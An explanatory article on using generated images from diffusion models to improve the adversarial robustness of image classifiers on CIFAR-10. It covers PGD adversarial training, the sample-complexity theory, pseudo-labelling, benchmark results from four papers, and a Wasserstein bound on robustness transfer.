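# Training on images from generative models to improve adversarial robustness

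## What is adversarial robustness, and why does it need so much data?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. With image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to see, yet a network that recognised the original gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the effect in deep networks in 2014. Researchers have since proposed many defences, many of which other researchers have broken.

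One defence that has lasted is to train the network on adversarial examples. This works up to a point, but it seems to need far more images than ordinary training. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups found an unexpected way to supply them by sampling new images from a generative model, a network that produces pictures resembling those in its own training set.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness depends on the threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make. In most of this literature, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, and the size of δ may not exceed a number ε. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

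Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue values, so a network receives an image as a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker move every number up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The standard ℓ2 limit of 128/255 applies to the combined size of the changes across the whole image. An attacker could move a single number by 128 steps or move every number by about 2.3.

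Both limits only roughly approximate "a change nobody would notice". Rotating a picture by a few degrees exceeds both, and a classifier that resists every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit may still misclassify the rotated picture. The norms are useful because they are exact, so different laboratories can compare results.

### Training against the attacker

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence down as a problem with two opponents in it. Let f be the classifier, θ its parameters, y the correct label and L the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for

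min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner part is the attacker's: for a given image, find the permitted perturbation that hurts most. The outer part is the defender's: choose parameters that keep the loss low on average even so. In practice this means training on the worst perturbation found for each image instead of on the image itself.

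Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the standard approach is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point inside the limit, computes which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and moves the result back inside the limit if it has left. It then repeats the process from the new point. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), an experimental survey from DeepMind, used ten steps of 2/255 for each image during training. The fast gradient sign method, an earlier and weaker attack, takes a single step.

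TRADES, a popular variant of the training loss from 2019, has two terms. The first rewards the right answer on the unmodified image, and the second penalises any change in the network's output under attack. A weight β sets the balance between them, because greater robustness usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

Nearly everyone uses wide residual networks as the classifiers. These are a family of image networks named by depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, a width multiplier of 10 and about 36 million parameters. WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters, and WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 are between these two in size.

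### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. One way this happens is gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist nearby but the gradients that PGD follows don't lead to them. Gowal and colleagues found that a WRN-70-16 trained with a loss called MART scored 71.08% against a 20-step PGD attack but 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks, so the PGD attack overstated its robustness by more than ten points.

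Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 so that laboratories would not choose the attacks used to test their own defences. It is a fixed set of attacks that need no tuning for each defence, and an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers mainly by their AutoAttack score. Robust accuracy below means accuracy under AutoAttack unless another attack is named. It is an upper estimate, since a better search might find a perturbation that AutoAttack missed. Certified accuracy is generally lower and tends to underestimate robustness, because it counts only the test images for which someone can prove the answer correct under every permitted perturbation, or guarantee it with high probability.

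Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, in which a network's error on attacked test images starts to rise during training while its error on attacked training images keeps falling. Ordinary training mostly lacks this problem. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured a network's test error under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255. The error was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and 51.4% by the end of training. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on a held-out set of images. But getting better at resisting attacks on training images while getting worse on new ones strongly suggests that the network has too few images to learn from.

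### Why robustness might need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already shown mathematically that a shortage of this sort can come from the learning problem itself rather than the network. They studied a toy problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, in which each data point is a list of d numbers. Each point is generated by picking a label y at random and adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the vector yθ. The two classes therefore form round clouds centred on θ and −θ, and the learner must find the direction of θ.

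The conditions are that θ has length √d, so that its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and that σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). Under them, one labelled sample is enough for ordinary classification. Multiply the sample by its label, use the result as the weights of a linear classifier, and with high probability the error is at most 1%. The robust version is harder. For ℓ∞ perturbations with ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, averaging the labelled samples gives at most 1% robust error once their number n reaches a constant times ε²√d. (Below that range of ε, one sample is enough here too.)

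The square root comes from a short calculation. If the weights w are scaled to length 1, the classifier's weighted sum on a fresh point of class +1 is the inner product of w and θ, plus noise of size σ. When n is small next to σ², the average of n samples is mostly noise, so after scaling, its inner product with θ is only about √d·√n/σ. For one sample and σ of order d^(1/4), this is of the same order as the noise, and it is safely larger if the constant in σ is small enough. The classifier is then usually correct because it adds up weak evidence from thousands of coordinates. An attacker can exploit the same sum by shifting each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which changes the sum by as much as ε√d. To withstand this, the classifier needs √d·√n/σ to exceed ε√d, so n must exceed ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

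That argument covers one simple classifier, but the paper's main theorem nearly rules out doing better with a cleverer method. Suppose θ is random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard Gaussian, and σ is a constant times d^(1/4). Then any learning algorithm given at most a constant times ε²√d/log d samples has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. This is almost one half, the error of a classifier that ignores the picture and always gives the same label. In the proof, the attacker uses the learner's samples to form the best guess of θ, then subtracts it. With so few samples, the guess is small enough to fit inside the attacker's limit, and subtracting it makes the two classes look alike to anyone who knows only those samples.

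A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so √d is about 55. The simplest form of the upper bound, which requires σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32, or about 0.23, gives 64ε²√d samples, which is 222 at ε = ¼. That many samples are sufficient, but the figure is very loose, because at such low noise one sample already satisfies the more detailed bound from which it is derived. A fairer setting is σ = 1.9, close to the most noise at which the paper's formulas still guarantee 1% ordinary error from one sample. There the detailed bound gives nine samples at ε = ¼. The lower bound, with the constants in its proof, is less than one sample at this dimension, so it doesn't rule out any sample size.

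The theorem describes how the number of training samples needed grows with the dimension d. Doubling the side of an image quadruples d, which for a fixed ε roughly doubles the number of samples needed for robust classification, while ordinary classification still needs only one. The theorem does not prove that 50,000 images are too few for robust classification on CIFAR-10. We also can't substitute 8/255 for ε in the formula, because ε there is relative to coordinates of typical size 1 in an artificial distribution.

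Schmidt and colleagues also gave a second toy problem, in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Here, rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes the attack, and one sample is again enough. Handwritten digits are somewhat similar because they are nearly black and white. When the researchers added a rounding layer to a network for digits, it needed far fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference. The researchers also observed that a learner with prior information about θ could get around the lower bound.

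For photographs, the evidence comes from experiments. In the same paper, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. I find no proof that connects the theorem to these results, but they are what one would expect if the toy problem reflects a real effect.

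### Half a million extra photographs

If the problem is a shortage of images, the obvious remedy is to collect more, but labeling them is expensive. In the spring of 2019, several groups independently noticed that most of the extra images don't need labels. A robust classifier gives the same answer for an image and for everything close to it, and training for that stability doesn't require knowing what the image shows.

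In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that in Schmidt's toy problem, a robust classifier needs only as many labelled samples as ordinary accuracy requires, and the extra data can all be unlabelled. Their method trains a first classifier on a few labelled samples, uses it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to a large number of unlabelled samples, and then averages those samples using the pseudo-labels. Many pseudo-labels will be wrong, but the errors mainly shorten the average and hardly change its direction. The noise shrinks as the number of samples grows, so the average ends up pointing close to the right direction.

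For photographs, Carmon and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures scraped from internet search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, so the style matches, but most of the pictures belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The team trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these", kept the 50,000 best-scoring pictures for each of the ten classes, and left out anything close to a CIFAR-10 test image. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES on the original 50,000 images plus these 500,000 reached 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the 62.5% figure to 59.53%.

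In their control experiments on SVHN, adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels for the same images raised it only to 86.4%, so almost all the benefit came from the images themselves. Two standard ways of making altered copies of the training images, cutting out patches and applying learned combinations of distortions, gave essentially no improvement. Ordinary training on the extra photographs, without any attacks, left a network with 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images help adversarial training but do not replace it.

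Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind reached much the same conclusion in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). They found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled images. Zhai, Cai and colleagues obtained a similar theoretical result for the two-cloud problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019). The groups worked separately, so their agreement is unlikely to be a fluke.

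Adding more images did not always improve robustness. When Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with their own classifier, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 extra images, 59.12% with 500,000, and 58.89% with a million. The last difference is small enough to be noise, but a levelling-off makes sense because lower-ranked images are less related to CIFAR-10.

The MIT and New York University researchers who created 80 Million Tiny Images took it offline in the summer of 2020 and asked others to stop using it and delete their copies. Lero, the Irish software research centre, credits the decision to work by its doctoral researcher Abeba Birhane with Vinay Prabhu, who had found thousands of images under racist and misogynistic labels. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the same racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and the collection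 also held pornographic pictures taken without consent. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed an automated process that used nouns from the dictionary database WordNet as search terms. Checking the images by hand was hardly practical, because there were 80 million of them and they were so small that people have trouble recognising what they show.

### The gap at the end of 2020

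A generative model was one possible substitute for more real images. The two kinds that matter most in later work are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, itself trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, classifies as real. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. The diffusion models that recur in this literature are DDPM, from 2020, and EDM, from 2022. Researchers commonly measure how close generated images are to real ones with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where a lower score means closer. FID passes both sets of images through an image-recognition network, summarises each set's features by their mean and spread, and measures the distance between the two summaries.

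According to *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), people commonly believed that generative models lacked diversity and that their images could not train a classifier as well as the original photographs could. The paper set out to test this belief.

Extra data still made a large difference. In October 2020 Gowal, Qin and colleagues combined everything that had helped in their experiments: TRADES, a WRN-70-16, a smoother activation function, and a running average of the network's weights during training. With only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network reached a robust accuracy of 57.14% at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. With 500,000 extra photographs from Tiny Images, which had by then been officially withdrawn, it reached 65.87%. Both figures come from AutoAttack plus one further attack, and AutoAttack alone gives almost the same results. The previous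 records were 53.74% without extra data and 59.53% with it. Better training raised both numbers, and the gap between them grew from about six percentage points to nearly nine.

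## How is generated data used in training, and what did the first studies find?

Researchers train a generative model on the original training set, sample many new images from it and label each one. They then run adversarial training as usual on a mixture of original and generated images. They don't need the generator after training, so the classifier runs at its usual speed.

Earlier defences such as Defense-GAN passed every incoming image through a generative model before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* that attacks tailored to these defences broke most of them. Training on generated images adds no such step for an attacker to get around.

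### Making and labelling the images

Four papers from 2021 to 2023 established the usual approach, working mainly on CIFAR-10. They trained the generator on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, because a generator trained on other photographs would have indirectly given the classifier outside data, and one trained on the test images would have made the test results invalid. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used a public copy of DDPM and confirmed with its creators that it had been trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

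Sampling from a diffusion model is slow. Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours to generate a million images on four graphics cards, using 250 steps per image. To save time, they used six million images that another group had already published and generated nine million more themselves. Researchers need to generate a set of images only once, since anyone can reuse a published set to train any number of classifiers.

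The DDPM models that these teams used for CIFAR-10 are unconditional, so they generate images without labels. The teams therefore used pseudo-labels, as Carmon and colleagues had for Tiny Images. DeepMind's labeller was a WRN-28-10 trained non-adversarially on the 50,000 photographs. It classified 95.68% of the test images correctly. The team kept sampling until it had 100,000 images for each of the ten classes.

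The Princeton team labelled its generated images with a more accurate network, LaNet, which classified 99.0% of the test images correctly. The team rejected another candidate because it depended on photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and the aim was to use no outside data. The candidate networks disagreed on the labels of up to 10% of the generated images. Some of these images were so poor that even a person would struggle to name what they showed. The team discarded an image if two networks gave it different classes and both were less than 90% confident, which improved robust accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

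Wrong labels do only moderate harm. In the October 2021 paper from DeepMind, Gowal and colleagues deliberately used a labeller that classified only 74.47% of test images correctly. A WRN-28-10 trained with a million DDPM images labelled this way reached a robust accuracy of 58.15%. The same network reached 60.73% with the good labeller and 54.44% with no generated images, so the bad labeller still gave more than half of the improvement.

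A class-conditional generative model takes a class as part of its input, so each image is labelled with the class the researchers requested and needs no separate labelling step. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used EDM this way in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. For their smallest set, they generated five million images, scored each one with an ordinary classifier, and kept the best-scoring 20% in each class. For larger sets, they kept every image.

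### Two ways of writing the mixture

Pooling all the images would leave the original photographs with almost no influence. With 50,000 originals and ten million generated images, a random batch would be 99.5% generated. Both groups therefore set the weight of the original images separately from their number. Sehwag and colleagues write the problem as

min over θ of γ · E_real [ L_adv(x, y; θ) ] + (1 − γ) · E_gen [ L_adv(x, y; θ) ]

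where E_real is the average over original images and their labels, E_gen is the average over generated ones, and L_adv is the loss on the perturbed version of x that the attack finds. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the real-data share. The team tried ten values on a ResNet-18, a small network with about 11 million parameters, and got the highest clean and robust accuracy at γ = 0.4. Each of their batches holds equal numbers of original and generated images, so γ works by weighting the loss. At 0.4, a generated image counts one and a half times as much as an original.

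Gowal and colleagues call the share α and write the pseudo-label into the formula:

min over θ of α · E_real [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ] + (1 − α) · E_gen [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), g(x) ) ]

Here f is the network being trained and g is the labeller. The attacker may perturb the generated image, but the label g(x) always comes from the unperturbed one. Because g only labels unperturbed images, an ordinary classifier with no resistance to attack can label the training data for a robust one.

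With α = 1 the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 0 the network trains on generated images only. In its runs, DeepMind used the TRADES loss instead of the formula's plain loss. It set α by fixing the mix of images in each batch, so α = 0.3 means three original images for every seven generated ones.

The two formulas describe the same objective. A batch with 30% original images gives on average the same loss as a batch with 50% original images and a weight of γ = 0.3. They differ in the amount of computation and in the random variation from batch to batch. The exact share of original images seems to matter little near the best value. With five million EDM images, Wang and colleagues compared shares of 0.2 and 0.3 in three settings, and 0.2 was ahead by 0.05 to 0.2 points.

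### One epoch in numbers

An epoch is normally one pass through the training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 images. Wang and colleagues keep an epoch at 50,000 images however many they have generated. If 30% of the images are original, an epoch has 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. With 512 images per batch, that makes about 98 batches, each with roughly 154 original and 358 generated images. An epoch takes as much computation as it would with 50,000 original images, because the number of attacks to compute is the same.

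Adding generated images reduces how often the network sees each picture. Over 400 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, it sees every original 400 times. If originals make up a share of 0.3 and there are a million generated images, it sees each original 120 times and each generated image 14 times. Larger generated sets reduce the repetition further. The longest DeepMind run used a set of 100 million generated images and lasted 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, so the network saw 100 million images in total, counting repeats. Some of those were original photographs, so it cannot have seen every generated image even once.

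Princeton's method pairs every original image in a batch with a generated one, so an epoch covers 100,000 images and takes twice as long as the baseline. The best DeepMind and EDM results also took longer to train, because they used many more epochs. Gowal and colleagues needed six hours on 32 of Google's TPU cores to train a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs. At that speed, 2,000 epochs would take about 30 hours.

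### Four papers in two years

Rebuffi and colleagues published first, on 2 March 2021. They wanted to close the gap between networks trained with and without Tiny Images by addressing robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls late in training. They suspected that averaging the network's weights during training would help most when this fall didn't happen. Half a million photographs from Tiny Images prevented it, so they looked for substitutes for those photographs.

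One substitute was CutMix, which replaces part of a training image with part of another. Three earlier papers had found that elaborate alterations of the training images did not improve robustness. But combined with weight averaging, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50%. The other substitute was a million DDPM images, which raised the same network's robust accuracy to 60.73%. On a WRN-70-16, the DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised it to 64.20%.

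Sehwag and colleagues at Princeton followed in April, and described the DeepMind study as independent and concurrent. They trained for 200 epochs with ten million DDPM images. Their WRN-34-10 reached 60.6% and their ResNet-18 reached 55.7%, compared with 53.1% and 48.7% for published networks of the same designs. They chose the ten million images from fifteen million by how hard they were to distinguish from real ones, which raised the WRN-34-10 result by 0.3 points over a random choice. Their paper also contains a theorem on when robustness carries over from generated images to real ones.

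In October, Gowal and colleagues published DeepMind's work on generated data as a separate paper. DeepMind had by then split its March paper into two, both accepted at the NeurIPS conference. Because the two DeepMind papers share that origin and largely the same team, they count as one line of evidence and the Princeton paper as another. The October paper's main new result was a WRN-70-16 trained with 100 million DDPM images, which reached 66.10%. The same kind of network had reached 65.87% a year earlier with Tiny Images.

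With this network, generated images had roughly matched real ones, though they needed a set 200 times as large. Gowal and colleagues say that it beat every RobustBench entry that used outside data. That was true of the leaderboard as they listed it, but a WRN-70-16 trained with Tiny Images and CutMix had done better in DeepMind's own March paper, reaching 66.56%. With a million DDPM images and no CutMix, the same network was still 2.3 points behind one trained with half a million photographs. Even so, researchers could now get results of this quality without relying on a withdrawn and offensive dataset.

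By early 2023, all the top RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 without outside data used DDPM images. Wang and colleagues, at Wuhan University and Sea AI Lab, replaced these with EDM images and kept nearly the same training procedure as the March 2021 paper. With 50 million images and 2,000 epochs, a WRN-70-16 reached a robust accuracy of 70.69% and a clean accuracy of 93.25%. The robust accuracy was a record at the time, 4.6 points above the previous best without outside data and 4.1 points above the best with it.

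The better generator accounts for only part of that advance. Wang's team also trained a WRN-70-16 with a million EDM images for 400 epochs and got 65.54%. In 2022, Pang, Lin and colleagues had reached 63.74% with a million DDPM images and the same network, batch size and number of epochs. Their training loss was different, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that switching generators added about two points. The other five points, from 65.54% to 70.69%, came with fifty times as many images, a larger batch and five times as many epochs.

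### How large is the gain?

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Princeton's headline figure of 7.5 points compares its WRN-34-10 with the original TRADES network from 2019. In 2020, Wu, Xia and Wang had already trained a WRN-34-10 to 56.17% robust accuracy without extra data, by perturbing the network's weights as well as its input images during training. Princeton's improvement over that result is about 4.4 points.

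The Princeton researchers knew of this work, because they used it as the baseline for the same network under the ℓ2 limit. Their method raised robust accuracy there from 73.7% to 77.8%, so about four points is a better estimate of how much it improved on the state of the art for a network of this size.

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind report an improvement of 8.96 points, from 57.14% to 66.10%, which needs a similar correction. The 57.14% baseline was the best result on the leaderboard, but CutMix had since raised a WRN-70-16 to 60.07% without any generated images. Compared with that result, the improvement is 6.0 points.

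The table compares each result from the four papers with the best result DeepMind reported in 2021 for the same network trained without generated images. These baselines used CutMix for the wide networks but not for ResNet-18. All results are for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Paper | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | DeepMind 2021, none generated | Difference |
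|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 85.97% | 60.73% | 57.50% | 3.2 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million, DDPM, with CutMix | 88.54% | 64.20% | 60.07% | 4.1 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 10 million, DDPM | 84.6% | 55.7% | 50.64% | 5.1 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 10 million, DDPM | 87.0% | 60.6% | 58.09% | 2.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 100 million, DDPM | 87.35% | 58.50% | 50.64% | 7.9 |
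| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% | 60.07% | 6.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million, EDM | 92.44% | 67.31% | 57.50% | 9.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% | 60.07% | 10.6 |

This standard is especially harsh on Princeton. The 2.5-point figure compares Princeton's network, trained with generated images, to DeepMind's, trained without them but with weight averaging and CutMix. The Princeton paper mentions neither technique. The figure therefore shows practitioners how much the Princeton network improved on the best alternative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

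Isolating that effect requires changing only the data and keeping the procedure fixed, and Wang and colleagues come closest to doing so. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with the same batch size, once on the original images alone and once with a million EDM images added. The run without generated images reached 54.37% robust accuracy at its best point, and the run with them reached 63.35%. This nine-point gain is larger than the Princeton group claimed.

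DeepMind's comparison in March 2021 was a little less controlled, because Rebuffi and colleagues also doubled the batch size and trained for 800 epochs instead of 400 when they added generated images. (The October paper repeats the same accuracies but gives the training length as 400 epochs.) The extra training is unlikely to have produced any of the 6.3-point gain, because longer training doesn't help a network that has only the original images. When Wang and colleagues extended such a run from 400 to 800 epochs, robust accuracy fell from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping.

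Chance is not a plausible explanation either. Rebuffi and colleagues trained their WRN-28-10 baseline ten times, and its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Wang's team repeated its run with a million images five times and found a spread of 0.12 points. Adversarial training takes too much compute for anyone to have repeated runs this many times with the largest networks. For those, DeepMind trained two copies and reported the one that did better on 1,024 held-out images, which could inflate the result slightly, but not by several points.

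### Clean accuracy and smaller networks

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, although there is usually a trade-off between the two. Princeton's WRN-34-10 classified 87.0% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 84.9% for the TRADES network, and the clean accuracy of its ResNet-18 rose from 82.0% to 84.6%. In DeepMind's experiments, adding a million DDPM images raised the clean accuracy of both the WRN-28-10 and the WRN-70-16 by about 1.7 points.

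DDPM images did not match real photographs on clean accuracy. The 2020 network trained with Tiny Images reached 91.10%, while the one trained with 100 million DDPM images reached 88.74%. Wang and colleagues' best network, trained with EDM images, surpassed both at 93.25%. The ordinary WRN-28-10 that the team used for scoring images had no adversarial training and was about three points more accurate, at 96.15%.

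Generated data can also make up for a smaller network. Sehwag and colleagues point out that their ResNet-18 was more robust than a WRN-34-20 trained without generated images (55.7% vs. 53.4%), although the WRN-34-20 has 16 times as many parameters. Their WRN-34-10 also beat the WRN-70-16 from 2020 (60.6% vs. 57.2%), which is nearly six times its size.

Some of these comparisons rely on weak baselines. The WRN-34-20 in the Princeton comparison dates from early 2020. A year later, Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same architecture to 59.25% with CutMix and no generated images, well ahead of Princeton's ResNet-18. DeepMind's ResNet-18, trained with 100 million generated images, reached 58.50%. That beats the 2020 record of 57.14% but not the 60.07% that a WRN-70-16 reached with CutMix. Princeton's WRN-34-10 does beat that WRN-70-16, but only by half a point.

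The EDM results are more conclusive. With 20 million images, the WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues reached 67.31%. No WRN-70-16 in the earlier papers had done as well, even with 100 million DDPM images or half a million real photographs, although a WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many parameters. This matters to anyone who runs the classifier, because generating images and training on them requires no further computation once training ends, while a larger network requires more computation every time someone uses it.

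## When does robustness learned on generated images carry over to real ones?

Researchers trained these networks mostly on generated images but tested them on photographs. A network could in principle resist attacks on generated images but not on real ones. Sehwag and colleagues proved that the robustness lost this way is at most the distance between the real and generated distributions, measured class by class. Their proof uses a different measure of robustness from the one on the leaderboard.

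### Average robustness

Take an image x with correct label y, and find the nearest point x′ that the classifier h labels as something other than y. The distance from x to x′ is how far an attacker has to move the image to succeed. It is zero if h already gets x wrong. Average robustness is the expected value of this distance:

Rob(h, D) = E over (x, y) from D of [ min over x′ with h(x′) ≠ y of d(x, x′) ]

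Here D is a distribution of labelled images and d is any distance between images, such as the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of their difference. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) lists this measure, the average minimum perturbation, among the original definitions of adversarial robustness.

Now let D be the distribution of real images and G the distribution of generated ones, which the Princeton group calls the proxy distribution. Suppose h learned only from a set S of n images sampled from G. Its average robustness on real images splits into three parts:

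Rob(h, D) = Rob(h, S) + [ Rob(h, G) − Rob(h, S) ] + [ Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, G) ]

Rob(h, S) is the robustness on the training images. The first bracket is the difference in robustness between new generated images and those used in training, and its size (averaged over possible training sets) is the generalization penalty. The second bracket is the difference in robustness between real and generated images, and its size is the distribution-shift penalty. Robustness on real images is therefore at least the robustness on the training images minus the two penalties.

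Training on 50,000 photographs has no distribution-shift penalty but a large generalization penalty, as robust overfitting shows. A generator can supply as many images as anyone wants, which should shrink the generalization penalty. The shift penalty remains, because drawing more images from G does not bring G closer to D. Generated images therefore improve robustness on real ones if they reduce the generalization penalty by more than the shift penalty they add.

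### The bound and its proof

Earlier theoretical work had studied the generalization penalty, so Sehwag and colleagues concentrated on the shift. They measured it with the conditional Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance treats a probability distribution as a pile of sand and asks how far, on average, each grain must travel to turn one pile into another if the sand moves in the most economical way. The conditional version does this separately for each class, so that real cats are matched with generated cats, and then averages over the classes:

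cwd(D, G) = E over classes y of [ min over pairings of E d(x, x″) ]

In each pair, x is a real image of class y and x″ is a generated one. The theorem states that if the classes are equally frequent in D and G, then for every classifier h,

| Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, G) | ≤ cwd(D, G).

To prove it, take one pair (x, x″) from the optimal pairing for class y, and let x′ be the nearest point to x″ that h does not label y. This x′ is also an error for x, and by the triangle inequality d(x, x′) is at most d(x, x″) + d(x″, x′). So the distance from x to its nearest error is at most the distance from x″ to its nearest error, plus d(x, x″).

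Averaging this over all pairs and all classes turns the left side into Rob(h, D) and the right side into Rob(h, G) + cwd(D, G). Swapping the real and generated images gives the same inequality in the other direction, which completes the proof. The argument doesn't depend on any property of h, so it holds for any network and any training method.

Suppose each "image" is a single number, and the classifier h labels positive numbers +1 and negative numbers −1. Real members of class +1 follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. Generated members have the same variance but a mean of 1.5. Class −1 is the mirror image, so it gives the same averages. In class +1, a positive number x is at distance x from the boundary, and a negative number is misclassified, so its distance counts as zero. For mean μ, the average distance is μΦ(μ) + φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function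 of the standard normal and φ is its density. The average is 2.01 for the real class and 1.53 for the generated one, a difference of 0.48.

Shifting every number by 0.5 turns one class into the other with the least movement, so the bound is 0.5. The actual difference is slightly smaller because of the numbers near or below zero. About 2% of the real class is already misclassified, and moving those numbers further onto the wrong side adds to the distance without reducing robustness.

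### Mixtures and the worst case

No model in the main experiments was trained on generated images alone. If a share p of the training distribution is real, the bound shrinks to (1 − p) · cwd(D, G), because that share does not need to be moved. With 30% real data, the bound in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the actual difference falls from 0.48 to 0.34.

Sehwag and colleagues give the real images a weight of 0.4, which cuts the bound by 40%. They remark that including real images should make little difference to the bound, since generated images far outnumber real ones and p is usually very small, but that would apply only if they simply pooled the two sets. The weighting also means that the same 50,000 real images supply 40% of the loss, so the network can overfit to them.

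The bound is also tight, meaning that no smaller number would be valid for every classifier and every proxy. For any classifier, one can build a proxy by moving each real image a fixed fraction α of the way towards its nearest error. Each image's distance to the boundary shrinks by exactly the distance it moved, so the loss of average robustness equals the Wasserstein distance between the real images and the proxy.

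A proxy like this is built to harm one particular classifier, but researchers train real generators before the classifier exists. Sehwag and colleagues left open whether some learning algorithm always does much better than the bound on average.

They also checked the theorem numerically on ten artificial classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions. They trained a four-layer network to be robust on these classes, made proxies by altering the mean and covariance of each class, and measured the network's average robustness on every proxy. The differences from its robustness on the original classes all stayed below the bound. They calculated the bound with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances and has an exact formula for normal distributions. This distance is never smaller than the ordinary Wasserstein distance in the theorem, so the check used a looser bound.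 Since the theorem is already proved, a numerical check would be more useful for showing how close the differences usually come to the true bound, but the looser distance makes that hard to judge.

### Why the theorem is about distance and not accuracy

No similar bound holds for ordinary accuracy. Suppose every generated image carries a faint trace that no photograph has. A flexible enough classifier could use the trace to label every generated image correctly and every real one wrongly, even though removing the trace moves each image almost no distance. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that such failures can occur however small the Wasserstein distance is, if the generated images don't cover the real ones.

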